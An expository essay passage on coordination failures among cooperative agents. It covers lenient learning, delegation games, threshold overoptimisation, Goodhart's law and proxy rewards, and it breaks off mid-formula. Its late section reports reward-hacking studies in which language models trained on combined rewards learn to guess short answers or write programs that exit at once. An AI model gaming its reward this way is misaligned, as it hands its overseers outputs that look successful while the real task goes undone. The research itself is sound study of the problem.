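*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes two main kinds of remedy. In lenient learning, agents make allowances for past bad results, since a partner's clumsy exploration may have caused them. In the other, agents reason about what their partner will do.

Claus and Boutilier had already tried an extreme form of optimism, in which each agent values an action as if its partner were sure to choose the best match. They tested it on the penalty game, where two pairs of actions give a reward of 10 and a safe pair gives 2. If the agents choose actions from different good pairs, both receive a penalty, which was 10 in this test. The optimistic agents did badly because each knew that two pairs gave 10 but ignored the evidence about which one its partner was aiming for. When Claus and Boutilier multiplied each optimistic value by the estimated chance of a match, the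 agents reached one of the best pairs every time. Agents that used a blend of optimistic and ordinary values were just as reliable and collected more reward along the way.

Newer learning systems also benefit from optimism. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports an average return of 275 in a repeated climbing game, against 175, 175 and 150 for the methods it was compared with. These figures are 25 times 11, 7, 7 and 6, so the optimistic agents found the best pair of actions while the others settled on worse ones. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern on a small grid where two agents have to meet. The best meeting place carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays to a neighbouring square. Risk-neutral agents tend to settle on a worse but safer place, and optimism makes the better one more likely.

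However, an optimistic agent, which discounts bad results, can't easily tell a partner's mistake from an action that really is bad. Caution may also work better with an unfamiliar partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested agents on a version of Overcooked, a cooperative game about cooking and delivering soup. Agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at every step did poorly, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of choosing between equilibria. Another method assumed imperfect, risk-averse players, which left only one equilibrium at each step, and it avoided this failure. When the two kinds of agent played together, the risk-averse ones earned around two to three times as much reward as their partners at moderate levels of risk aversion. Allowing for imperfect play without risk aversion gave no such advantage.

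These results don't necessarily conflict. Two agents that learn together can each act on the assumption that the other will improve, but an agent that meets a stranger has to cope with whatever the stranger has already learned.

Another approach is to make the task easier at first. Shi and Liu (*CURO*, 2022) found that several standard kinds of learning method suffer from relative overgeneralisation. They first trained the agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then carried what the agents had learned over to the real task. This overcame severe cases with three learning algorithms. However, the designer has to know how to alter the rewards, which is easier in a test game than in a task whose best solution nobody has seen.

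So the fault is treatable in games where researchers already know the answer, but there is less reason for confidence elsewhere. *Negotiated Reasoning* gives a theoretical argument that agents can provably avoid the fault. However, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that no convergence theorem supports the older optimistic and lenient methods, which are ways of selecting an equilibrium designed for this particular averaging problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in which each agent's behaviour depends on its partner's policy, still uses the climbing and penalty games as tests more than 25 years after they appeared.

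### Outbidding an ally

Allies can also waste resources by competing for them. Manheim describes agents with limited funds that bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent gets a share proportional to its bid and can spend the rest of its funds on using that share. The agents all care about the total value the group produces.

Two laboratories might each have 100 to spend and bid for time on the same telescope. If both bid 5, each gets half the time and has 95 left for research. If both bid 40, each still gets half the time but has only 60 left. The higher bids cost them 70 of their joint research money without giving either laboratory more telescope time.

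The waste depends on another of Manheim's assumptions, that the agents optimise without coordinating and without knowing about one another beforehand. Two laboratories with the same goal may both bid high because each wants to make sure that good research gets done and doesn't know what the other intends. If they were equally good at using the telescope and knew each other's bids, either could help the group by bidding a little less.

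Agents have more reasons to compete when they differ. If the laboratories disagree about which research matters most, each has a reason to want control of the telescope. A less skilled laboratory may win telescope time and use it badly, which harms its own goal. Manheim's real-world example is grant applications, which he thinks sometimes take scientists so much effort that the result is a net loss. He adds, citing the political economist Elinor Ostrom, that people can prevent such waste only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism to deal with it.

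Contention harms teams more on some tasks than on others. *Coordination Matters* (2026) studies teams that share a task reward but still clash over who does which task. For five agents and twelve tasks, it added a training penalty for every agent that lost a clash. Clashes fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% under three learning methods, but the team's return on the task itself changed by less than 0.4% in every case. Clashes apparently did little harm here, or the agents lost elsewhere what they gained by avoiding them. Either way, the number of clashes would have been a poor proxy for the team's success.

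### Agents that act for different people

Most real agents act on someone's behalf. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies settings in which several people, the principals, each delegate to an agent. An agent's utility may differ from its principal's and from other agents' utilities. The group aim is the principals' average welfare, and each agent's utility is a local proxy for what its own principal wants.

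In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A (a motorway) and route B (a road along the beach). A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, but loses 3 if both cars take A and 2 if both take B. The passengers have their own preferences.

| First car / second car | Cars' utilities | Cars' average | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
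| A / B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B / A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B / B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car gets more from A than from B whatever the other car does, so both take A. The cars' welfare then averages 3 when it could have averaged 4, and the passengers average 2.5 when they could have had 5.

The price of anarchy, a term from computer science, is the gap between the best possible welfare and the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. For the cars it is 1. For the six travellers with the connecting road it is 54 minutes, because their total is 552 minutes instead of 498. Other writers express it as a ratio, which is about 1.11 for the travellers.

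Sourbut and colleagues split the possible causes of a bad outcome into four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Value for the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1/3 for the first car, 5/6 for the second |
| Individual capability | What an agent achieves with the best and worst it could achieve, given the others' actions | Depends on how the cars choose |
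| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of all the agents | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | The agents' welfare with the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome | 0 if both take A, 1 if they split up |

Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change its preferences, so Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale every utility function to a standard form before they measure the distance between two of them. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that distance, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Collective alignment uses the distance between each agent's standardised utilities and the group's, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences.

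An agent has an individual capability of 0.9 if it gets at least 90% of the way from its worst possible outcome to its best. If those outcomes are worth 0 and 10, it gets at least 9. Collective capability is the fraction of the price of anarchy that the agents recover by working together. If the cars choose well individually and have a collective capability of 0.5, their average welfare is at least 3.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether they cooperate by talking, making commitments or following a norm.

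### Small gaps and large losses

Sourbut and colleagues use three small games to prove that high scores on some of these measures don't make up for a low score on another.

Their Lemma 2 uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents get 0.99 each if both cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays perfectly, so both defect. They lose 98% of the range between the worst and the best conceivable welfare, and different payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%. Perfect obedience can't prevent this, because the principals' own interests conflict.

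Lemma 4 shows that the loss need not shrink as the agents' goals grow more alike. It uses the Traveller's Dilemma. In a version with a hundred options, two players each claim a whole number from 1 to 100. If they claim the same number, both receive it. Otherwise the lower claimant gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher claimant gets the lower number minus 1.

The players' payoffs never differ by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 101, so their interests are nearly the same. If both claim 100, both get 100. But one of them could claim 99 and get 101. The other would then do better by claiming 98, and this undercutting can continue down to 1. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 1, so each gets 1 instead of 100, a loss of 98% of the payoff range.

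With more options, the players' goals become still more alike, but the loss grows. Collective alignment approaches 1 as the loss approaches 100%. Yet if the payoffs were exactly identical, claiming 100 each would be an equilibrium. A tiny difference matters so much because it lets a player gain by undercutting the other. The first undercut raises that player's payoff by 1 but lowers the total by 1, from 200 to 199, so the rewards aren't factored. Each undercut adds only a small loss, but nothing stops the players from undercutting again.

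For designers, this means that near-identical goals are no guarantee, because agents with very similar utilities can still have rewards that aren't factored.

Lemma 5 concerns small mistakes. In one game, two agents each get 1 if both choose A, and A is always an agent's best choice. If its partner chooses B, an agent gets 0.01 for choosing A, 0.0099 for B and nothing for a third action. An agent that answers B with B therefore gives up only 1% of what it could still get. But if both agents choose B, each gets 0.0099 instead of 1, even though each has an individual capability of 0.99.

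Each error is small only relative to the best result still possible after the other agent's error. An evaluator who tested one agent against a partner already playing B would see nothing alarming. The lemma proves that such games exist but doesn't show that they are common. Sourbut and colleagues add that in many games small mistakes do limited damage, because every outcome that slightly imperfect agents could settle on is close to a true equilibrium.

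### Adding up the losses

Theorem 1 puts the causes into one formula. Let L be the principals' loss, meaning the best average welfare they could have had minus what they get. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The first term is the proxy error. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The term is zero if every agent has exactly the same preferences as its principal.

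The bracket holds the agents' own losses. The first part compares w₀, their welfare in the worst equilibrium between perfect players, with w_ε, the same measure for players who make errors of size ε. The difference is the most that individual mistakes can add to the loss. In the second part, w⋆ is the best welfare the agents could achieve, so w⋆ − w₀ is the price of anarchy. CC is collective capability, and 1 − CC is the share of that gap that the agents fail to recover. The factor r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

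The remainder, R, covers differences in how much weight people get. Sourbut and colleagues had to include it because even perfectly aligned, perfectly capable agents may strike the wrong compromise. In the two-car example, the first passenger's utilities span 2 points and the second's span 6, while both cars' utilities span 6. Suppose each car ranked the outcomes exactly as its passenger did but kept its span of 6. A trade that gave the first car 2 points and took 1 from the second would raise the cars' total but lower the passengers' total, because the first passenger would gain only two-thirds of a point and the second would lose a full point. R disappears if the conversion rate between agent and principal is the same for everyone, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

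For the two cars on route A, the bound on the passengers' loss is 3.67, and their actual loss is 2.5. With the distance measure from Sourbut and colleagues' worked example, the proxy error contributes 2.33 to the bound, the cooperation failure 0.67 and the remainder another 0.67.

The terms add up, so removing one leaves the others. If the cars learned to cooperate but kept their own utilities, they would split up, but they would have no reason to prefer either way of doing so, since both give them an average of 4. One way gives the passengers their best outcome, and the other leaves them 2 short of it. If instead each car took on its passenger's utilities but didn't coordinate, both splits would be equilibria, because neither car could gain by changing its route alone. The passengers could again end up 2 short.

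When the shared objective is exactly right and every agent holds it, the proxy error and the remainder are both zero. Collective alignment is 1, and every agent prefers the best outcome to any other. Only the bracket is left, so any loss comes from a failure to coordinate. In the climbing game, for example, agents stuck at a payoff of 7 when 11 was possible lose 4 this way.

The theorem gives an upper limit, and separate errors can sometimes cancel. Suppose all six drivers had satnavs with an old map that left out the connecting road. They would misjudge their options but keep the three-three split, saving 54 minutes in total. So a designer who corrects only one error may make the result worse.

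Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games. In one set, they held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. They judge that alignment mattered more than capability in these games because coordinating is easy when there are so few outcomes. One sign of alignment's importance was that collective alignment set an upper limit on the principals' welfare even under otherwise ideal conditions. Further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes showed the same overall pattern, but that limit was looser in larger games and at lower values of the fixed measures.

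These simulations are weak evidence of how real agents behave, because no agents learned or negotiated in them. Sourbut and colleagues listed the outcomes that fitted a given level of capability and averaged the principals' welfare over them, so welfare was almost certain to rise with capability when alignment was high. They considered only outcomes in which no agent randomises. The theory assumes one agent per principal and principals who take no actions of their own.

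Applying the bound also requires estimates of the measures. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was much easier to estimate from limited data than capability. Estimating capability requires comparing what the agents did with what they could have done, and agents with fixed habits may never reveal the alternatives. Sourbut and colleagues' method needs observations of the agents acting both separately and together, so testing each agent only on its own gives no estimate of how well they will cooperate.

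### Signals, conventions and messages

If agents already share the right objective, a simple rule can be enough to coordinate them. The six drivers on the old roads could agree that the three with the lowest number plates go north. This would save the 33 minutes they lose on average by tossing coins, and they would never have to talk again. No driver who cares about the total would want to break the rule. Claus and Boutilier mention conventions like this, along with communication, as alternatives to learning by repeated play.

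A message can also help both agents settle on 0 in the climbing game. If A announces that it will pick 0, B has no reason to suspect a trick, because A would lose as much as B from a mismatch. The message only has to make a match likely enough to justify the risk. The agents also need to know that 0 and 0 gives a reward of 11. Claus and Boutilier's agents that learn the value of every pair of actions could use such a message straight away, but agents that only track the average reward for their own actions wouldn't know what to propose.

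*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) gives experimental evidence that agents benefit from linking their choices when they act. It tested agents on a coordination game with a penalty for mismatches. All the standard methods became much less successful, but agents whose policies accounted for how their actions depend on one another held up well. In another test, the experimenters removed the links between agents and kept only the extra computing capacity, and the agents failed in the same way as independent ones. This fits the result about centralised critics, where information about the other agents was available during training but didn't shape each agent's choices when it acted.

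A common signal coordinates agents less reliably when their interests differ. Suppose a coin toss that both cars see decides which takes A and which takes B. Each would average 4, instead of the 3 it gets when both take A. But the car sent to B gets 2 and could get 3 by taking A anyway, so the signal needs a commitment or penalty to back it up. If both cars received their average welfare as a team reward, the car sent to B would have no reason to switch, because switching would cut its reward from 4 to 3. A shared objective thus makes coordination easier to sustain, even though it doesn't determine which plan the agents should follow.

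Sourbut and colleagues say a common signal changes the game, because each agent then chooses a rule for responding to the signal instead of a single action. In their view, agents in a true Prisoner's Dilemma can only defect, and agents with better means of cooperating wouldn't be in one. Much of the work of getting agents to cooperate then falls to whoever builds those means, and Manheim warns that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too.

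Better coordination also makes agents more effective at pursuing a wrong objective, as it did for the drivers who optimised for the readings from the road authority's traffic counters.

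## When the shared measure is wrong or breaks under combined pressure

The traffic counters gave the drivers a measure that was wrong from the start. A measure can also be right for each agent acting alone and fail only when all of them act on it. Manheim describes two models in which this can happen without any selfish agent.

In the first, group overoptimisation, a measure rises with the goal up to a critical level that no agent can exceed alone. Beyond that level, every rise in the measure harms the goal. Suppose the critical level is 10 and three agents can each raise the measure by 4. One agent gets it to 4 and two get it to 8, and the goal improves each time. The third takes it to 12, and the rise from 10 to 12 harms the goal. Someone who tested the agents one at a time or in pairs would find the measure reliable at every level those agents could reach.

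The second model, catastrophic threshold failure, has exact numbers. Each agent i controls one variable, xᵢ, and its local proxy is simply the size of xᵢ. All the agents have the same goal:

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T

G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

Here a is a starting value and T is the threshold. Take ten agents, with a = 0 and T = 50.

| Each agent's x | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
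| 6 | 60 | −60 |

Both steps in the table raise every local proxy by 1. The first step adds 10 to the goal and the second subtracts 110. One agent is enough to cause a drop. If it goes from 5 to 6 while the other nine stay at 5, the total is 51 and the goal falls to −51. Below the threshold, the local proxies work as factored rewards, so an agent's experience there gives it no reason to expect the goal to fall.

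Now let the agents see the total and know the threshold. At a total of 50, an agent that cares about the goal has nothing to gain from adding 1, since this would cost the group 101. So everyone stops. The agents' motives are the same as before, and only their information has changed. A group that has overshot can even repair the damage if its members react one at a time. At a total of 60, the first agent to react would cut its x from 6 to 0, leaving 54, and the second would cut from 6 to 2, which brings the total back to 50. (If all ten reacted at once, they would all cut to 0 and the goal would be 0 too, which is the coordination problem again.)

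The agents don't need to see the total if they know that the threshold is 50 and that there are ten of them, because a quota of 5 each is enough. But they do need to know something about the threshold, and Manheim points out that people often don't identify such limits until something breaks. In his example of overfishing, each fleet can see its local stock, but the fish population collapses when the catch across all regions passes some limit. It then recovers very slowly, so a two-step repair isn't available. Manheim adds that real fleets are usually selfish as well, which makes the problem worse.

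Manheim warns that aligned goals can aggravate such failures, and a simple example suggests why. If ten agents each push a quantity up or down by 1 at random, their pushes mostly cancel, and the quantity typically moves by about 3. If they all push in the same direction, it moves by 10. Without the disagreement that limited its movement, the system can leave the range where the measure worked.

Limiting how hard each agent optimises isn't a reliable fix. One proposal is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Manheim thinks this can keep a single agent from accidentally over-optimising, but can't prevent failures that arise from interactions between agents. If ten agents each reach 6, they do the same harm whether they were content with 6 or strained to get there.

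### When nobody knows where the limit is

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 60. For a total S in that range, the chance of staying within the threshold is (60 − S)/20, and the expected goal is S(50 − S)/10. That is 40 when S is 40, 22.5 when S is 45 and 0 when S is 50. Agents that share the goal should therefore stop at 40, which avoids a catastrophe. If they could learn the threshold each time before acting, they would get 50 on average, so not knowing it reduces the expected goal by a fifth.

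The problem is worse if the agents disagree about where the limit is. Say the limit is 50 and each of ten agents estimates it with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5. All ten want the same thing, can see the total, and trust each other's intentions. But any agent that thinks there is still room will add more, so the total climbs to the highest of the ten estimates, which is 57.7 on average. Agents that think the group has gone too far can cut back, but the agent with the highest estimate will add back whatever they cut.

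Pooling the estimates would help a great deal, because the average of the ten has a standard deviation of only 1.6. The average is still too high about half the time, so the group would need a safety margin. If it stopped 5 short of the average, it would cross the threshold less than once in a thousand tries. Mutual trust can't replace pooling, because agents who are right to trust each other's motives may still be wrong about the threshold.

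### A shared objective that leaves something out

In many groups the shared objective omits something that people care about, usually because nobody could measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising such an objective, called the proxy, ends in a loss. In its model, the world is a list of features, each a number with a lowest possible value. True utility rises with every feature. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one. Raising any feature uses more resources, and only states within the resource limit are feasible. True utility, the proxy and resource use are all continuous functions of the features. The optimiser moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy value it can reach.

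Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, and the optimiser could use them to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the process can't have settled yet.

This argument applies to any number of agents. A group that agrees on the proxy and coordinates perfectly behaves like a single strong optimiser. The six drivers who followed the long roads' counters behaved in much the same way. The three roads without counters reached the longest travel times that six drivers can cause, 60 minutes at each bottleneck and 16 on the connecting road.

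Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, optimisation ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. For a society that starts with 3 of each, this lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25.

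Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows how large such losses can get under a condition called compactness. Roughly, the condition requires that moving indefinitely in any direction the budget allows, ignoring the features' lower limits, eventually pushes utility below any given level. It holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, some omitted feature could bring utility permanently below that level if its own minimum were low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, optimising for happiness would end with a utility of about −5.7.

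Neth objects to this condition on two grounds. First, it's too weak to explain actual failures, because the harm depends on how low the omitted features can go. If the same society starts with 2 of each, its utility rises from 4 to 4.25 under the happiness proxy, although compactness holds. Second, it's too strong, because it excludes any utility with a lower limit. Neth applies an S-shaped function to x + y that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change and optimising for happiness leads to the same corner, but compactness now fails. The second objection seems decisive, because a condition meant to explain why proxies fail shouldn't depend on how utilities are scaled when the ranking of states stays the same.

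He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If it holds, the first theorem implies that optimising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves everyone worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only for the society that starts with 3 of each.

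Before adopting a shared objective, a group can use Actual Balance to check whether the objective omits anything whose complete loss would leave the group worse off than now, whatever it gained elsewhere. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for papers with no significance at all. The group only has to rank outcomes to make this check, not assign numbers to them. However, the results concern the long run and don't show when the decline begins, and Neth's model leaves out uncertainty and strategic interaction.

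One remedy is to change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under a compactness assumption, an optimiser reaches the true optimum if its proxy always covers the features that currently matter most and least per unit of cost, while the other features stay fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and its importance, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse overall, looking for a better proxy, and starting again. That seems sensible for a single decision-maker, but in a group somebody has to notice the decline and everybody has to stop. Neth also mentions that legal or institutional reasons may keep people optimising a proxy that has already failed.

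### Harmless, useless and harmful optimisation

Sometimes a measure differs from the goal because of something closer to noise than a missing feature. It then matters how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study scores made up of the true goal plus an error. An easy way to understand their results is to ask what we can infer about the goal from a given score.

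In this example, each candidate's true value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a random pick is worth 0.5 on average. The table gives the average true value of candidates at a given score. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the frequency of the power-law errors falls with size x as x^(−3.5).

| Kind of error | Score of 2 | Score of 11 | Score of 101 |
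|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Power law | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

When errors are normally distributed, choosing candidates with higher scores keeps helping. To score 11, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of 10, and a candidate worth 0 needs an error of 11. Both errors are extremely rare, but an error of 10 is more than 36,000 times as likely as one of 11, so a score of 11 almost certainly belongs to a good candidate.

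Further optimisation is useless when errors are exponentially distributed. An error one unit larger is 2.7 times as rare, however large the error already is, so we learn no more about a candidate from a score of 101 than from a score of 2.

If the measure's errors follow a power law, optimising beyond mild selection does harm. Errors of 100 and 101 are almost equally common, so a candidate with a score of 101 is practically a random draw. Pushing the score from 2 to 101 therefore loses the improvement that mild selection achieved.

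Selecting strongly on a measure can backfire even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case where the errors average zero at every value of the goal but have thicker tails when that value is worse. In that case, the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection tightens.

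Such errors can arise from feedback. In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose among 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content. Their measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction, but it underestimated how addictive the content was. The version that scored best on this measure had a real score of 986, while the best available version would have had a real score of 56,539. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but the algorithm's actions changed the people it was meant to satisfy, as also happens in groups of agents.

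These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them doesn't change the basic result. The correlation fades among the top scores, but the goal keeps rising. They call this case benign. They also study a case with a thick-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low. There the goal sinks to its minimum as the score rises, and it sinks faster when the error has a thinner tail, because a huge error is then plausible only if the goal is very low. So thin tails aren't always safer, and the dependence between error and goal also matters.

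*Take Goodhart Seriously* infers from these two papers that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because it covers only certain families of distributions and nobody knows which of them fits human preferences. Simulation results are more mixed. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and optimised each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell.

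That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it does show that the pattern can be common without being universal. They also found that the decline was less severe when they trained short-sighted agents, which suggests that a flawed objective can do more damage when agents plan further ahead.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the decline. More recent work looks for guarantees that hold even if the proxy is wrong in the worst possible way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a known reference policy, meaning a way of behaving whose results designers have already seen. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that this policy produces. For a new policy they prove that

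true gain ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

where P is the gain on the proxy, D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference, and both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and P = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 if D is 2. If D is 10, the bound is −0.41, so the same gain on the proxy no longer guarantees any real improvement. Training agents to maximise this bound gave better worst-case results in five test environments than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference.

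The guarantee applies only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy also reaches. This seriously limits its use for the ten agents with a threshold of 50. If their total has never gone above 50, they have only seen the proxy and the goal correlate perfectly, and their past behaviour contains no information about what happens at 51.

### The same error ten times over

A group can use several measures where a single agent might have only one. Whether this helps depends on whether the measures are wrong in the same ways.

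Let the goal have a variance of 1 and an average of 0, and let a measure add an independent error that also has a variance of 1, with both normally distributed. The best prediction of the goal is then

score × goal variance / (goal variance + error variance).

A score of 3 therefore predicts a goal value of 1.5. (Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same kind of coefficient for candidates above a high cut-off.) Suppose ten agents score the same candidate with ten different measures whose errors are independent. The error in their average has a variance of only 0.1, so an average score of 3 predicts 3/1.1, or 2.73. If all ten use one common measure, they get the same 3 ten times and the prediction stays at 1.5, although the agents may take the identical scores as strong confirmation.

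Most real cases lie somewhere in between.

| Correlation between the measures' errors | Prediction from ten measures | Prediction from an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the errors in different measures have a correlation of 0.1, combining an unlimited number of measures does no better than combining ten independent ones. The same problem arises when language model designers train several reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, and combine their scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such reward models share systematic errors, so combining them reduces reward exploitation without eliminating it.

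Independent measures improve the prediction only if the agents pool them. If ten agents each back a different candidate with a score of 3, without pooling their scores, they can still expect only 1.5 from each, but they spread their risk. If the errors are independent, the total averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2.2. If all ten instead back the same candidate because a common measure gave it a 3, the total still averages 15, but the standard deviation is 7.1. The chance of a total below zero then rises from negligible to about 1.7%, which should matter to a group that must avoid a catastrophe.

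### Combining several rewards

Averaging helps when each measure is a noisy reading of the same goal. Designers of language models, however, often combine rewards because each covers something the others leave out, for example by adding a reward for short answers to a reward for correct ones. Li and colleagues found that the combination itself can cause the failure, even though it seems a natural defence against omitted features. They trained single models, but the same problem can arise in any group that adds several measures together and shares the total.

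Their theory uses a simplified model with two main behaviours. The easy behaviour always earns the secondary reward, but earns the primary reward only when one response can satisfy both. The demanding behaviour is to attempt the actual task. Suppose each reward is worth 1, one response can satisfy both 10% of the time, and an attempt at the task otherwise succeeds 90% of the time. The easy behaviour then earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 on average. The demanding behaviour earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the secondary reward 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01.

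The easy behaviour scores only 0.09 higher than the demanding one, but training keeps reinforcing it until the model does nothing else. Li and colleagues prove this for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving just one, as long as the secondary reward can be earned more reliably. This happens whichever behaviour the model favoured at the start. If people actually want 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the easy behaviour is worth 0.19 to them and the demanding one 0.83.

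Experiments bore this out. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen3 language model on hard maths problems and gave a second reward for answers of under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then counted the share of new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts. These are the results for the larger version:

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
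|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 90%, brevity 10% | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards were weighted equally, the model stopped reasoning and just guessed. The rewards were compatible, since short correct solutions existed, but guessing was easier to learn.

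Reducing the weight of the second reward also failed here. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because some answers are shorter. The rescaling then gives a bonus of 0.1 the same effect as a bonus of 1. In another test, the second reward went to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. A 10% weight was harmless in the larger model, but it led the smaller one to give negative answers 99.9% of the time, and the share of problems solved fell to 4%. Testing that weight only on the larger model would not have revealed this failure.

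The last row of the table shows Li and colleagues' proposed remedy. With their settings, a wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can no longer gain reward by giving a short wrong answer. A correct answer earns 0.5, or 1 if it is also short. The model solved slightly fewer problems than when rewarded for correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter. The method gave similar protection in programming tasks, where equal weights had taught the models to write programs that exit at once, because these earned a reward for speed.

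Li and colleagues decide which reward should come first by training the model briefly on each one alone and picking the reward that changes its behaviour least. They reason that an easily exploited reward tends to pull a model towards odd shortcuts. This method selected correctness in every test. They acknowledge that a small change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want. Their method also assumes that one reward deserves priority, which suits maths problems with known answers better than a group aim with several equally important parts.

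A rule for combining measures also cannot restore something that none of the measures covers. Neth makes this point about sets of proxies in general, and the road network gives an example. Suppose the road authority adds a counter at the southern bottleneck, so that three of the five roads now have one, and the six drivers again cooperate to minimise the measured total. Three take the northern route and three take the shortcut. This split minimises the measured total, but it sends all six drivers through the northern bottleneck, which still has no counter. The real total is 648 minutes, which is better than the 816 minutes they took with two counters but 96 minutes worse than the 552 they would take if each drove selfishly.

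## Agents who share the goal but compete on the proxy

The drivers who followed the traffic counters had a bad objective. Many people know that their measure is flawed and care about the goal behind it, but their pay, promotion or job still depends on the measure. A teacher may want her pupils to think for themselves but earn a bonus only for their test scores.

### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers bonuses based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm.

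In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The list of efforts, t, brings the employer a benefit B(t) and costs the agent C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of the efforts, x₁, x₂ and so on, and pays

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here β is the fixed wage and each α is the bonus for one unit of a signal. An agent who dislikes risk to degree r values this contract at

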